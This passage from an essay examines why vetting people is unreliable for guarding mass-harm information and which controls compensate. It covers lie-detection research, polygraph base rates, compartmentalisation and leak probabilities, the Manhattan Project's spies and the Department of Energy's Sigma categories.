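# Controls in place of personal trust for protecting the most dangerous information

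## Dangerous information, unreliable vetting and the controls that can stand in for it

Some information would help people kill or injure others in very large numbers. Designs for nuclear weapons are the classic example, and the genetic sequences of lethal viruses are a newer one. Governments, biology laboratories and AI companies hold such information and can't lock it away completely, because some of their staff have to work with it. They protect it partly by vetting, or judging whether a person deserves trust. Formal vetting uses records, interviews and sometimes a polygraph test, while informal vetting relies on acquaintance, reputation and general impression. These organizations also limit what even trusted people can open, copy, combine or pass on.

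Auditors and security staff call such a limit a control. A mitigating control reduces the harm when another safeguard is weak or fails, and the weak safeguard here is the vetting of people. Mitigating controls matter most against insiders, people with legitimate access who misuse it. Insiders have usually passed whatever vetting there was, as the FBI agent Robert Hanssen had while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

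### Data, ideas and attention

The usual term for dangerous information, "information hazard", comes from Bostrom (2011). *Information Hazards* defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom's catalogue is deliberately broad and includes spoiled endings and lost bargaining advantages as well as weapons. The concern here is only information that could help someone cause mass harm.

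Bostrom distinguishes data hazards from idea hazards. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such details. The idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and merely demonstrating that a bomb works makes it more likely that someone else will succeed in building one.

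How dangerous an idea or detailed data is depends on who gets it. A state with laboratories and physicists gains a lot from an idea and could in time produce the data itself. A lone attacker gains much less from the idea because he lacks the skill to work out the details. So the material that most needs guarding is detailed enough to substitute for expertise: sequences, working designs, tested methods, or an AI system that can supply them. The few ideas that would show an already capable group a route it had not considered need the same protection.

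Bostrom also describes an "attention hazard". An adversary has a huge number of possible methods to choose from, most of them poor, and anyone who draws attention to the good ones shortens the search, even if every fact involved is already in print. This makes secrecy awkward to maintain, because a list of an organisation's most closely guarded information shows adversaries what is worth stealing, and a clumsy attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

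### How well people judge other people

Someone who wants access in order to do harm will lie about it, so vetting depends a good deal on somebody noticing the lie, and people are poor at this. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without equipment or training. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies, partly because they tended to believe people. They classed about 56 per cent of statements as true, although in most of the samples exactly half were lies.

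The results give little reason to think that some judges are much better than the average. The best sample of judges scored 73 per cent and the worst 31, but these extreme scores came from small samples, and the studies differed little once Bond and DePaulo allowed for sampling error.

A better objection is that these experiments do not much resemble vetting. The typical statement lasted 52 seconds, and in 94 per cent of the samples the judges had no earlier exposure to the speaker. Somebody who has known a colleague for ten years has far more to go on, and communities that share secrets on the basis of acquaintance assume that this helps. There is less evidence on this, but it tends to suggest the opposite. A friend can check a story against a long history, but the liar knows what the friend knows and can watch the friend's face for disbelief. *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful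 than Truth-Telling*, a review of research on lying, describes experiments in which people who lied to friends got better at managing their manner over time than people who lied to strangers. It concludes that familiarity probably favours the deceiver, since listeners seldom expect a lie. *Motivated Interpretations of Deceptive Information* reports two experiments which found that people might suspect a stranger of cheating for profit but possibly do not suspect a friend. That wording is cautious and the game had low stakes, so the finding is weak evidence on its own.

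A shrewd or wary temperament does not seem to make vetting more reliable either. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments* draws on a large replication in which trusting people believed more statements than others did but were no better or worse at telling which were true. Confidence is also a poor guide to who can detect lies, because most people have it. In one of the surveys for *Individual differences in self-reported lie detection abilities*, about 82 per cent of participants reported that they could detect lies.

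Machines can detect lies better than people can. In the experiment reported in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, unaided people were right 46 per cent of the time, which did not differ significantly from chance, and a machine-learning system was right about 67 per cent of the time. But even a much better detector would still fail because malicious people are rare.

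### Ten spies among ten thousand

The standard illustration is in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which paid particular attention to screening at US Department of Energy laboratories. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The council imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph test more accurate than the evidence supports. An agency can make such a test sensitive, to catch most spies, or lenient, to spare most innocent people. The first two rows of the table give the council's figures. The last row applies the accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found for unaided judges to the same workforce, assuming for simplicity that every spy lies and everyone else tells the truth.

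| Screening method | Spies flagged | Spies passed | Innocent people flagged | Spies among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph, sensitive setting | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | about 1 in 200 |
| Polygraph, lenient setting | 2 | 8 | 39 | about 1 in 20 |
| Unaided human judgement | about 5 | about 5 | about 3,900 | about 1 in 800 |

The 1 in 200 follows from Bayes' rule. A spy has a 0.8 chance of failing the sensitive test and an innocent employee a 0.16 chance, but innocent employees outnumber spies by 999 to 1:

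P(spy, given a failed test) = (0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999) ≈ 0.005

For a failed test to mean even odds of guilt, the test could flag no more innocent people than spies, or 8 of the 9,990 innocent employees. The polygraph in the example flags 200 times as many. The interviewer in the last row, who has ordinary abilities, does even worse. When the interviewer decides that an employee is lying, the chance that the employee is a spy rises only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 800, so the interview gives the agency almost no information.

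An agency could in principle accept the false alarms. If it dismissed all 1,606 people who failed the sensitive test, it would remove eight of the ten spies but lose about a sixth of its staff. That might be sensible for a small project with many more applicants than places. Two spies would remain, though, and two may be enough when the information could help someone cause mass harm. Doctors who screen for rare diseases face the same problem, and they deal with it by giving everyone who fails the first test a second, more accurate one. The National Research Council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph, and advised agencies that insist on using it to treat a failure only as a reason for detailed investigation.

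Actual screening probably works less well than in the example. All 57 studies that the council used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, where the examiner asks about one definite act. Screening questions are vaguer, and an employee may not know whether some remark years ago counts as revealing classified information. In screening before employment, the examiner also has to infer from past conduct what someone will do later. An applicant with no thought of betrayal on the day of the test will pass it truthfully, but may change his mind in five years.

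Formal vetting still has some value. The council thought it likely that polygraph screening deters some violations and some poor applicants, and that it draws out admissions, largely because people believe it works. But managers who overrate the test may relax their other precautions, leaving the agency less safe than it would have been without the polygraph. Informal vetting has the same difficulty identifying the few malicious people, and there is less evidence that it helps. Nobody records its results, so nobody can count its misses, and a group may take several years without an incident as proof of its good judgement when they only reflect how rare malicious people are.

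### Compensating for a weak safeguard

Accountants have long had to deal with safeguards they know are weak. In a small firm, the same clerk may have to handle the cash and keep the books, which creates an opportunity for theft. Accountants address this with a compensating control, which McGraw Hill's *Key Terms*, an auditing textbook's glossary, describes as a control that reduces the risk from a weakness elsewhere. Its example is a bank reconciliation, in which someone who has nothing to do with the cash compares the firm's books with the bank's. The clerk can still steal, but the theft is hard to hide for long.

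Under *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditing companies' controls, a compensating control has a "mitigating effect" only if it operates precisely enough to prevent or detect an error that could be material, meaning large enough to matter. A reconciliation that would miss a million-dollar theft, for example, would not meet this condition.

Computer security has a stricter term for a similar idea, "compensating controls". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes baselines, which are sets of controls that a system of a given sensitivity should have. NIST's glossary entry *compensating controls* defines these as measures that an organisation uses in place of baseline controls and that give "equivalent or comparable protection". Older definitions, in NIST's *compensating security control*, explicitly include management and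 working practices as well as technology.

Hardly any control meets NIST's test as a substitute for reliable vetting, because file permissions don't reveal who is malicious. Auditors use a test that fits better, which is whether the control keeps the damage below the level that matters after the first safeguard has failed. Applying this test to dangerous information means assuming that a malicious person has got in and working out what he can do.

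Finding and correcting losses afterwards, as accountants do, works less well for secrets than for money. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), published by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, divides controls into preventive ones, which stop an unwanted event, and detective ones, which discover it afterwards, and tells managers to consider the preventive ones first. GAO explains that how well a detective control works depends on how quickly the problem is corrected. An agency can recover a wrongful payment, but it cannot recover a secret from the people who have read it. Detection still helps to catch an insider before he takes more, and the prospect of it may deter him from taking anything. But the first loss is permanent, which is a reason to spend more on prevention than an accountant would.

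### What each control does

| Control | How it works | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Rules and mechanisms decide who can open, copy or use given material | Prevents |
| Need-to-know | Each person gets only the information that their task requires, however trusted they are | Limits |
| Compartmentalisation | The organisation divides the information so that few people, or none, hold enough of it to cause the harm | Limits |
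| Two-person rule | Two authorised people must act together before a sensitive step can happen | Prevents, deters |
| Auditing | A system records who did what with the material, and someone else examines the records | Detects, deters |
| Institutional review | An appointed body decides, under stated criteria, whether people may do, share or publish the work | Prevents |
| Managed access | The holder releases material only to applicants who meet stated conditions, often in tiers by hazard | Prevents, limits |
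| Trusted research environment | Approved users analyse data inside a secured computer system and cannot take the data away | Limits |
| Cryptography | Encoding makes material unreadable to anyone without the key | Prevents |

Need-to-know, the least familiar of these controls to outsiders, limits what people with a security clearance can see. A clearance only makes someone eligible to see classified information, as ClearanceJobs, a trade site for people with clearances, explains. Under the official definition, NIST's *need-to-know*, an authorised holder of the information must still decide that the recipient requires it to carry out official duties. For the most closely held US programmes, the *Glossary Handbook* of US defence security terms also lists a formal briefing and a signed non-disclosure agreement as conditions of entry.

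Need-to-know is useful against insiders because it replaces a very hard question, whether an engineer is loyal, with an easier one, whether the engineer's task requires a particular drawing. A supervisor can usually settle the second question in a minute. The weakness is that the supervisor may not want to refuse a friend, or may take the applicant's word for what the task involves.

The two-person rule also benefits from the rarity of spies, which makes screening unreliable. With 10 spies among 10,000 employees, the chance that two employees picked at random are both spies is a little under one in a million, which no vetting procedure can match. In practice, pairs are not random, and a spy can choose a shift, recruit a partner, or rely on a bored colleague to sign without looking. GAO warns that accountants face the same limit when they separate duties so that no single employee controls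 a whole transaction, because this cannot rule out collusion. The PCAOB adds that a senior manager can override controls.

Auditing detects misuse only if someone independent of the insider reads the records promptly. Unread logs may still improve the behaviour of staff who do not know that nobody reads them.

Institutional review is used mostly for dual-use research, whose results can be used for both good and harm. It can act earlier than any other control in the table, because a body that turns down an experiment prevents the dangerous result from being produced. But reviewers have to learn what is dangerous about a proposal in order to judge it, so each of them becomes one more person who knows. Every control similarly leaves someone with access. The administrator who sets file permissions can usually read the files, and whoever holds a cryptographic key can use it. Controls therefore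 reduce the number of people an organisation has to trust, but it has to trust those who remain more.

### How fast secrets leak

An example from the AI company Conjecture's internal secrecy policy illustrates the case for dividing information and the damage that a single exception can do. If 30 people know a secret and each independently keeps it with probability 0.95, the chance that all 30 keep it is 0.95^30, or about 0.21, so the secret will probably leak.

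If the secret is instead divided into five parts, each useless without the others, each part can go to a separate group of six. A part stays safe if all six of its holders keep quiet, which has probability 0.95⁶ = 0.735, so it leaks with probability 0.265. The chance of losing the whole secret falls from 79 per cent to 0.265⁵, or about one in 770, although the 30 people are no more trustworthy than before.

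Then add a coordinator who knows all five parts, because somebody has to put the work together. If the coordinator is as reliable as everyone else, the whole secret leaks through that one person with probability 0.05, and the overall chance returns to about 5 per cent. Nearly everything that the division achieved beyond that level is gone. The pattern holds for other levels of reliability:

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | All 30 keep an undivided secret | All five parts leak | The whole leaks, with a coordinator |
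|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.0000007 | 0.010 |
| 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.0013 | 0.051 |
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.023 | 0.12 |

With a coordinator, the risk of a leak is roughly the chance that the coordinator talks. So an organisation that needs a coordinator would do better to concentrate its vetting on that person than to spread it over 30 people.

Division does not reduce the number of leaks, and the chance that at least one part gets out is still 79 per cent. It reduces how much an outsider learns from a leak, but only if the parts really are useless alone. If a competent outsider could reconstruct the remaining two parts from any three, the figure of one in 770 means little.

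The calculation also assumes that leaks are independent, so that one person's leak makes another's no more likely. Many ordinary circumstances break this assumption. The five groups may eat lunch together, or keep their files on the same server, where one intruder could take everything. The same recruiter may have chosen all of them and misjudged the same kind of person each time, or a foreign intelligence service may set out to find one talker in each group. Even a 2 per cent chance of a single event that exposes all five parts would raise the total risk from 0.13 per cent to about 2.1 per cent, about sixteen times as high. Dependence makes an undivided secret safer. If all 30 people always behaved alike, it would survive with probability 0.95, and dividing it would gain nothing.

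Leaks also become more likely over time. If each person has a 0.95 chance of keeping the secret for a year, then after ten years each part has leaked with probability 0.95, and all five have leaked with probability 0.79. A patient adversary collecting the parts would probably have all of them by then.

### Whether a shared secret can last

That last figure gives some support to a more radical objection, made in *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong. The essay starts from the old joke that two people can keep a secret if one of them is dead, and argues that a secret is therefore stable only when nobody, one person or everybody knows it. It also assumes that nothing can be all that dangerous once literally everyone knows how it works. On this view, a secret shared by a small group protects nobody and just gives the group a head start over everyone who will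 learn it later. The essay concludes that anyone who holds such a secret, and suspects that one other person has it too, ought to warn the local government and then publish.

The argument from instability is insufficient. The author concedes that "permanently stable" is different from "stable for a long time", and the guardians of dangerous information generally aim for the latter. If a method for making a pathogen stays within a small group for ten years, other people can use that time to develop vaccines and improve the detection of outbreaks. Similarly, Bostrom writes that a country leading in military research may expect its discoveries to leak eventually and still stay a few steps ahead, although he suspects that it may be infeasible to keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond the enemy's level.

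The argument depends on its premise about universal knowledge, which is true only of some hazards. Governments can control the materials for a nuclear weapon even if everyone knows roughly how one works. When an attack needs only common equipment, there are no scarce materials to control, and publication would add attackers much faster than defences. A commenter on *My Mental Model of Infohazards* distinguishes hazards that society can mitigate from those it cannot, and points out that a lone discoverer is badly placed to tell which kind he has found. That seems a good reason to consult somebody competent in confidence rather than publish.

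The objection does affect how secrecy ought to work. Secrecy that will probably fail within a decade or two is worth its drawbacks only if somebody uses the time. The objection also makes refusing to produce the information more attractive, since by the essay's own reasoning a secret that nobody knows is stable.

### What a person remembers

Controls can restrict access to files, systems and meetings, but they cannot remove what someone has already learned. This limitation matters less when the information is too long to memorise. Hardly anyone can remember a long genetic sequence, let alone the billions of numbers that make up a large AI model, so a system that stops people from copying such data protects most of its value. An idea, however, may be short enough to state in a sentence, and when an employee who knows it leaves, the organisation depends on a signed non-disclosure agreement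 and the employee's own discretion to keep it secret.

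## Compartmentalisation in the Manhattan Project and after

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs for the United States between 1942 and 1945, with a workforce that reached about 125,000 people. Its leaders didn't expect vetting alone to keep the secret, so they also limited how much any one recruit could find out. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, they were hiring so many people from such varied backgrounds that some spies would probably get in however good the clearance procedures were. They also had to assume that Germany, Japan and even the Soviet Union would eventually learn of the programme.

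Compartmentalisation began before General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took over the Manhattan Project in September 1942. Refugee physicists had asked colleagues in 1939 to hold back papers on uranium fission, and the government committee that supervised uranium research from 1940 already required strict compartmentalisation. Groves extended it from a few university laboratories to factories and whole towns.

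### Groves's system

In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Groves called compartmentalisation the very heart of security, and he applied a strict need-to-know rule. Much of the separation was geographic. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State produced plutonium, Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs, and most staff at one site knew little about the others. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Groves alone knew the whole project, which made him the coordinator in the earlier leak arithmetic, the person whose indiscretion could have undone the division. In an interview published by Manhattan Project Voices, he recalled that, as far as he knew, even Vice-President Harry Truman learned nothing about the bomb until he became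 President.

A typical production worker knew almost nothing about the project. At one Oak Ridge plant, young women, many just out of high school, turned knobs on control panels to keep needles within a set range. Supervisors told them which readings were good but not what the machines were for. Kenneth Nichols, the officer who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, recalled in his memoir that these operators beat a team of scientists in a production contest, because the scientists kept stopping to investigate small fluctuations. So ignorance did not seem to hurt routine work, and an operator who wanted to betray the project could reveal little beyond a plant's location and some meter readings. Many employees learned what they had been working on when the radio reported the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

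Los Alamos was different because nobody could say in advance which scientist's knowledge would help solve which problem. A chemist's result could change what a theorist had to calculate, and neither would have known to ask the other. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory, insisted on weekly colloquia for staff with white badges, which were given to scientists whose work entitled them to hear about the laboratory's problems as a whole. Technicians and clerks wore other colours and heard much less. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, presents a memo in which Oppenheimer sought a compromise between the free exchange most of his scientists wanted and the compartmentalisation Groves demanded.

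Groves disliked making an exception to compartmentalisation at Los Alamos, but he accepted it in return for strict security around the laboratory, which stood on an isolated mesa behind fences and had its mail censored. The exception was also easier for him to accept because Los Alamos was only part of the project. Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial, but as one of many critical components. Still, the colloquia gave a large group of people most of what a foreign bomb designer would want to know, so security inside the laboratory depended heavily on having vetted them correctly.

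### Two judgements about people

Oppenheimer was the hardest case. He had contributed to Communist-supported causes, the last of them through party channels in the spring of 1942, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former Communists. Groves appointed him in February 1943 knowing that he had only an interim clearance. That June, Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, who was investigating suspected Soviet espionage at Berkeley, reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Pash suggested that Groves could replace Oppenheimer, train a deputy to take over from him, or bring him to Washington and make clear how much the government knew. Pash recommended the last option, along with assigning Oppenheimer two bodyguards who would really be counterintelligence agents monitoring him.

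Pash thought Oppenheimer would cooperate to protect his own future and the honour that a successful bomb would bring, but did not claim that Oppenheimer was loyal. Groves's biographer Robert Norris, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, similarly describes the general's skill at tying other people's ambitions to his own.

Groves visited Los Alamos and on 15 July ordered Oppenheimer's clearance. A few days later he repeated that it should go through without delay, "irrespective of the information which you have", because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project". In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Groves explained in 1954 that his security officers "could not and would not clear him", but that he had read the original interview reports himself because the officers would often miss the significance of technical matters. The Army also kept Oppenheimer under surveillance,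 following him, opening his mail and tapping his telephone.

No good evidence has emerged that Oppenheimer spied. Using extensive notes from the KGB's archives, John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev concluded in *Spies* (2009) that he did not. This doesn't show that Groves was a good judge of loyalty, because spies were so rare that clearing almost any physicist would probably have turned out well. Groves also had the strongest motive of anyone to clear him, since his orders were to finish the bomb as early as possible.

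Klaus Fuchs joined the project with far less scrutiny. He was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933 and joined the British atomic programme in 1941. When Britain sent him with a group of scientists to help the Americans at the end of 1943, Groves accepted its assurance that it had investigated them. The German consul in Bristol had told the local police in 1934 that Fuchs was a communist, but MI5, the British security service, had discounted the report because it came from the Nazi government. MI5's declassified files show that its officers later decided against mentioning his politics to the Americans. Groves admitted in his memoir that accepting Fuchs was a mistake, but could not see how he could have avoided it without insulting an ally.

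Groves saw the evidence against Oppenheimer and approved him anyway. For Fuchs, he had only someone else's conclusion and did not know how weak the evidence behind it was, so he had no reason to take extra precautions. A strict rule against anyone with a communist past would have excluded Fuchs if the Americans had been told about his past, but it would also have excluded Oppenheimer, the project's scientific director.

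### What three spies could pass on

At least four people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union during the war. Klehr and Haynes publicly identified the fourth, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, and historians know little about what he passed on. They know much more about Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass. These three worked at the same site, so comparing them gives a rough test of what compartmentalisation achieved there.

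| Spy | Position | What he could learn | What he passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist, first in New York and then at Los Alamos | The theory of one method of enriching uranium, and later the full design of the plutonium bomb | Detailed technical reports on both |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist at Los Alamos | The main principles of the plutonium bomb, from his own experiments and from colleagues | An early account of the design |
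| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | The parts that his workshop made, and what he overheard | Rough sketches and a partly mistaken description |

Need-to-know worked best against Greenglass. He testified in 1951 that he had not known he was working on an atomic bomb until his wife told him. She had heard it from his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who was working for Soviet intelligence. Greenglass then began learning more by listening and asking questions, but physicists who examined his main sketch in 1966 found it crude. This was partly because he had little scientific training and could easily have misunderstood a document that Fuchs would have grasped at once.

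Hall was 18 when he arrived and far junior to many of the people from whom the laboratory withheld information. He was told more than they were because he was a physicist. In the autumn of 1944, while on leave in New York, he contacted Soviet intelligence and offered to tell what he knew.

Fuchs did the most damage, partly because he moved between sites. In New York, compartmentalisation had limited what he could learn. He later told Michael Perrin, a British atomic official, that only at Los Alamos did he realise the full scale of the American programme and the importance of plutonium. His transfer in August 1944 added the central problems of bomb design to what he already knew about enrichment. Each posting was reasonable for the task, but under need-to-know, access depends on what a person's next task requires, regardless of what he already knows.

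Open discussion also meant that Soviet scientists received independent reports on the same design from Hall and Fuchs. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who supervised the Soviet programme, worried that the Americans were feeding him false information, so a second source was valuable. If the two men had known different halves of the problem, neither could have confirmed the other's report.

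None of the three worked in the huge production plants. But George Koval, a Soviet agent whose role became widely known only in 2007, worked at Oak Ridge, where the Army gave him a job in radiation safety. Safety officers had to go wherever there was a hazard, so his duties took him across boundaries that confined most of the staff.

The project's investigators missed all of these spies at the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), drawing on the declassified official history, counts more than 1,500 leak investigations. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, most of the leaks that agents uncovered came from carelessness or ignorance. Spies are harder to detect because they try not to leave the traces that careless people do.

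### How much time the Soviet Union gained

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, essentially a copy of the American plutonium bomb, in August 1949, years before most American officials expected it. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs, Greenglass and two other spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence from the American project, which puts the gain at two or three years at most. Estimates of the gain usually range from one to two years. The Soviet Union first tested an improved domestic design in 1951, which fits that range fairly well.

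Historians who think espionage saved the Soviet Union less time point out that it had very little uranium in 1945. Soviet teams searching Germany that year found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide, and Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, reportedly said that the find had saved about a year. If ore and reactors limited the programme's speed, better design information would mostly have let the designers finish early and wait for bomb material. Soviet scientists also repeated many of the measurements in the stolen reports to check that the reports were genuine, which used up some of the time saved.

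The argument over uranium seems strong for the bomb's design, but it is weaker for earlier choices. Knowing which methods the Americans had chosen helped Soviet managers decide where to spend scarce resources. The American government itself disclosed some of this in August 1945 in the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that described the main routes to a bomb. Soviet publishers soon issued a translation in a large edition. Groves had approved the report partly to mark the limit of what scientists could say in public.

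So compartments probably account for little of the remaining delay. They kept Fuchs from knowing how to run Hanford, but even with perfect notes on Hanford, Soviet engineers would still have had to build a similar plant.

### What the compartments cost

Compartmentalisation had its most alarming effect at Oak Ridge. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, describes it in *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985). His colleague Emilio Segrè visited the plant and saw workers handling and storing enriched uranium in ways that could have started an accidental chain reaction and released a lethal burst of radiation. The workers did not know of the danger because the Army had withheld the physics that explained it. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff understood what they were handling. The Army gave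 way, and engineers redesigned the storage.

This was an ordinary failure of need-to-know. Staff at Oak Ridge had no reason to ask about a hazard they did not understand, and the people in New Mexico who understood it could not see how Oak Ridge stored its uranium. Only a visitor permitted to move between the two sites noticed that Oak Ridge needed the information.

Ignorance slowed skilled work too. Feynman also describes a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. He got permission to tell them, and they began to work nights and invent better methods. The group had taken nine months to finish three problems, and then finished nine in three months. Feynman had also changed how the group worked, so the explanation didn't account for all of the ninefold gain in speed, but he gave it much of the credit. Workers who could improve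 a method need to know what the work is for, unlike the operators of the Oak Ridge control panels, who only had to keep a needle in range.

Divisions between organisations led to duplicated work. The Navy ran its own research on uranium enrichment under the physicist Philip Abelson, largely cut off from the Army's project. Oppenheimer did not realise until the spring of 1944 that Abelson's process, though too weak to make bomb material alone, could supply the Army's plants with partly enriched uranium. Groves rushed to build a plant for it at Oak Ridge and later counted not seeing this earlier among his greatest regrets. Compartmentalisation was only part of the reason for the delay, because Groves had visited the Navy's laboratory in 1942 and dismissed the work as too slow.

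The rules also drove people away. Edward Condon, the associate director of Los Alamos, resigned in the spring of 1943 after about six weeks. Groves had reprimanded Oppenheimer, in Condon's presence, for discussing plutonium production with the head of the Chicago laboratory, where staff were working on plutonium production. Condon wrote that he found the concern with security morbidly depressing.

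Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at Chicago, complained the most persistently. He had led the refugees who tried to stop publication on fission in 1939, but he objected to keeping scientists on the same project from talking to one another. After the war he claimed that this had delayed the bomb by about 18 months. Nobody can check that figure, and Szilard had been quarrelling with Groves for years. But if he was even half right, compartmentalisation delayed the Americans by about as much time as some historians think espionage saved the Soviets.

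Szilard argued openly with the security rules, and Groves treated him as a security risk. On 4 July 1945 Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask what Szilard had discussed with him two years earlier. According to *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*, any mention of secret information could have supported a charge under the Espionage Act. A month before that letter, Fuchs, who kept quiet about the rules, had met his courier in Santa Fe and handed over a description of the plutonium bomb.

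### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the project to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and turned wartime secrecy into permanent law, mainly through a new category called Restricted Data. Most government secrets are classified individually, when an official decides that they need protection, whereas all information on certain subjects is Restricted Data from the moment it exists and stays secret until the government decides to release it. The current definition, in the Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026), covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to produce energy.

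The law applies even to information that a private citizen works out alone. This closes a gap, since an outsider's working design would be as dangerous as a stolen one, but it also means that someone with no clearance may create a secret without realising it. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author, Howard Morland, had pieced together from interviews and unclassified sources. Newspapers then published similar material and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on whether the restriction was constitutional. The attempt to stop the article had made it famous, much as Bostrom's account of attention hazards would predict.

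The Act also changed vetting. In 1943 Groves had weighed the risk of clearing Oppenheimer against the value of the work. When asked in 1954 whether he would clear him under the Act, Groves said he would not. He read the law as making any reasonable presumption of danger enough to refuse, "I don't care how important the man is". The Commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance that year. In 2022 the Department of Energy, the Commission's successor, voided the decision because it judged the process flawed.

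### The Sigma categories

The department now divides weapon information by subject into categories called Sigmas, so that a clearance doesn't give access to all of it. After new orders in August 2026, three are active. Sigma 14 covers the vulnerability of US weapons to unauthorised use, or to someone blocking their authorised use. Sigma 15 covers the systems that prevent unauthorised use, and Sigma 20 covers crude or improvised nuclear devices that a terrorist group might try to build.

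None of the orders ranks the three, but Sigma 14 appears to be the most restricted. The Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2010), a version no longer in force, required sites to count their Sigma 14 material every year and to put it only on computer networks specifically approved for it. Neither rule applied in full to Sigma 15.

Its 2026 replacement, the Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026), sets out what a person needs beyond a clearance:

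1. The person's duties must create a general need to know Sigma 14 information.
2. The use control site coordinator, an official responsible for this material at each laboratory or plant, must approve a formal access authorisation in that person's name.
3. For each discussion or document, the person must also have a specific need to know the information in it. Anyone sending the material must check this beforehand.

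The last requirement does the most to limit an insider, provided that colleagues are willing to question somebody whose credentials are in order.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Covered persons subject to a CI evaluation and polygraph* also lets the department randomly select people with regular access to Sigma 14 or 15, or to improvised-device designs, for a counterintelligence evaluation that includes a polygraph. Anyone who refuses cannot have access to the protected material, according to FindLaw's copy of the companion rule. Polygraphs are bad at distinguishing rare spies from everyone else, so random selection probably deters spies more than it detects them.

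The new order is looser than the old one in some respects. The 2010 version limited each authorisation to a year, required refresher training at least every two years, and had staff sign a notice about the polygraph. The 2026 version omits these requirements and leaves more to local policy, so each site may decide whether to keep them. But it also omits the provision that allowed several senior officials to grant access verbally and complete the paperwork later.

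The Department of Energy also abolished Sigma 18, which had covered complete weapon designs and the computer codes used to develop them. It defined the category as information that would let another country build a credible weapon with little research or testing. What Fuchs gave away nearly fits that definition. Such designs remain Restricted Data, and access still requires a high clearance and a need to know, but no longer a separate Sigma authorisation. The order gives no reason for the change. Fewer categories are easier to apply consistently, and the department had already dropped ten older ones in 2011, but abolishing Sigma 18 removes a barrier between a cleared insider and a complete design.

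The Department of Energy restricts where staff may work with Sigma 20 information, as well as who may have access to it. Its *Nuclear Counterterrorism* (2026) allows design-related work on improvised devices only at locations designated by the director of the department's Office of Nuclear Threat Science. Groves used a similar method, but computers make it harder to apply because a network can carry a document to every site at once. The department therefore bans all Sigma material from SIPRNet, the military's shared network for secret information, and allows nuclear weapon data only on networks that can enforce need-to-know for each piece of it. The Code of Federal Regulations also puts system administrators with access to classified systems in the pool for random evaluations, whether or not their own work involves weapons.

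## Cleared insiders on US government networks: Hanssen, Snowden and Teixeira

Klaus Fuchs had to carry what he knew out of Los Alamos in his head or on paper. Fifty years later, the US government kept many of its secrets on computer networks, and a cleared employee could search a large part of an agency's files from one desk. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), and Jack Teixeira, a technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, all took secrets from such networks. All three had passed the vetting for a top-secret clearance and were subject to need-to-know rules. They mostly took intelligence reports and details of American spying, little of which would help anyone build a weapon, but a government that keeps weapon designs on its networks has to rely on the same kinds of control.

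Insiders like these are a tiny share of the workforce, but they turn up regularly. *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002) cites a count of 80 federal employees and contractors convicted of espionage between 1982 and 1999. The report came from the Webster Commission, which the Attorney General set up in response to Hanssen's arrest. The commission also heard testimony that since the 1930s foreign agents had got into every US agency involved in national security except the Coast Guard.

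### What Hanssen could see

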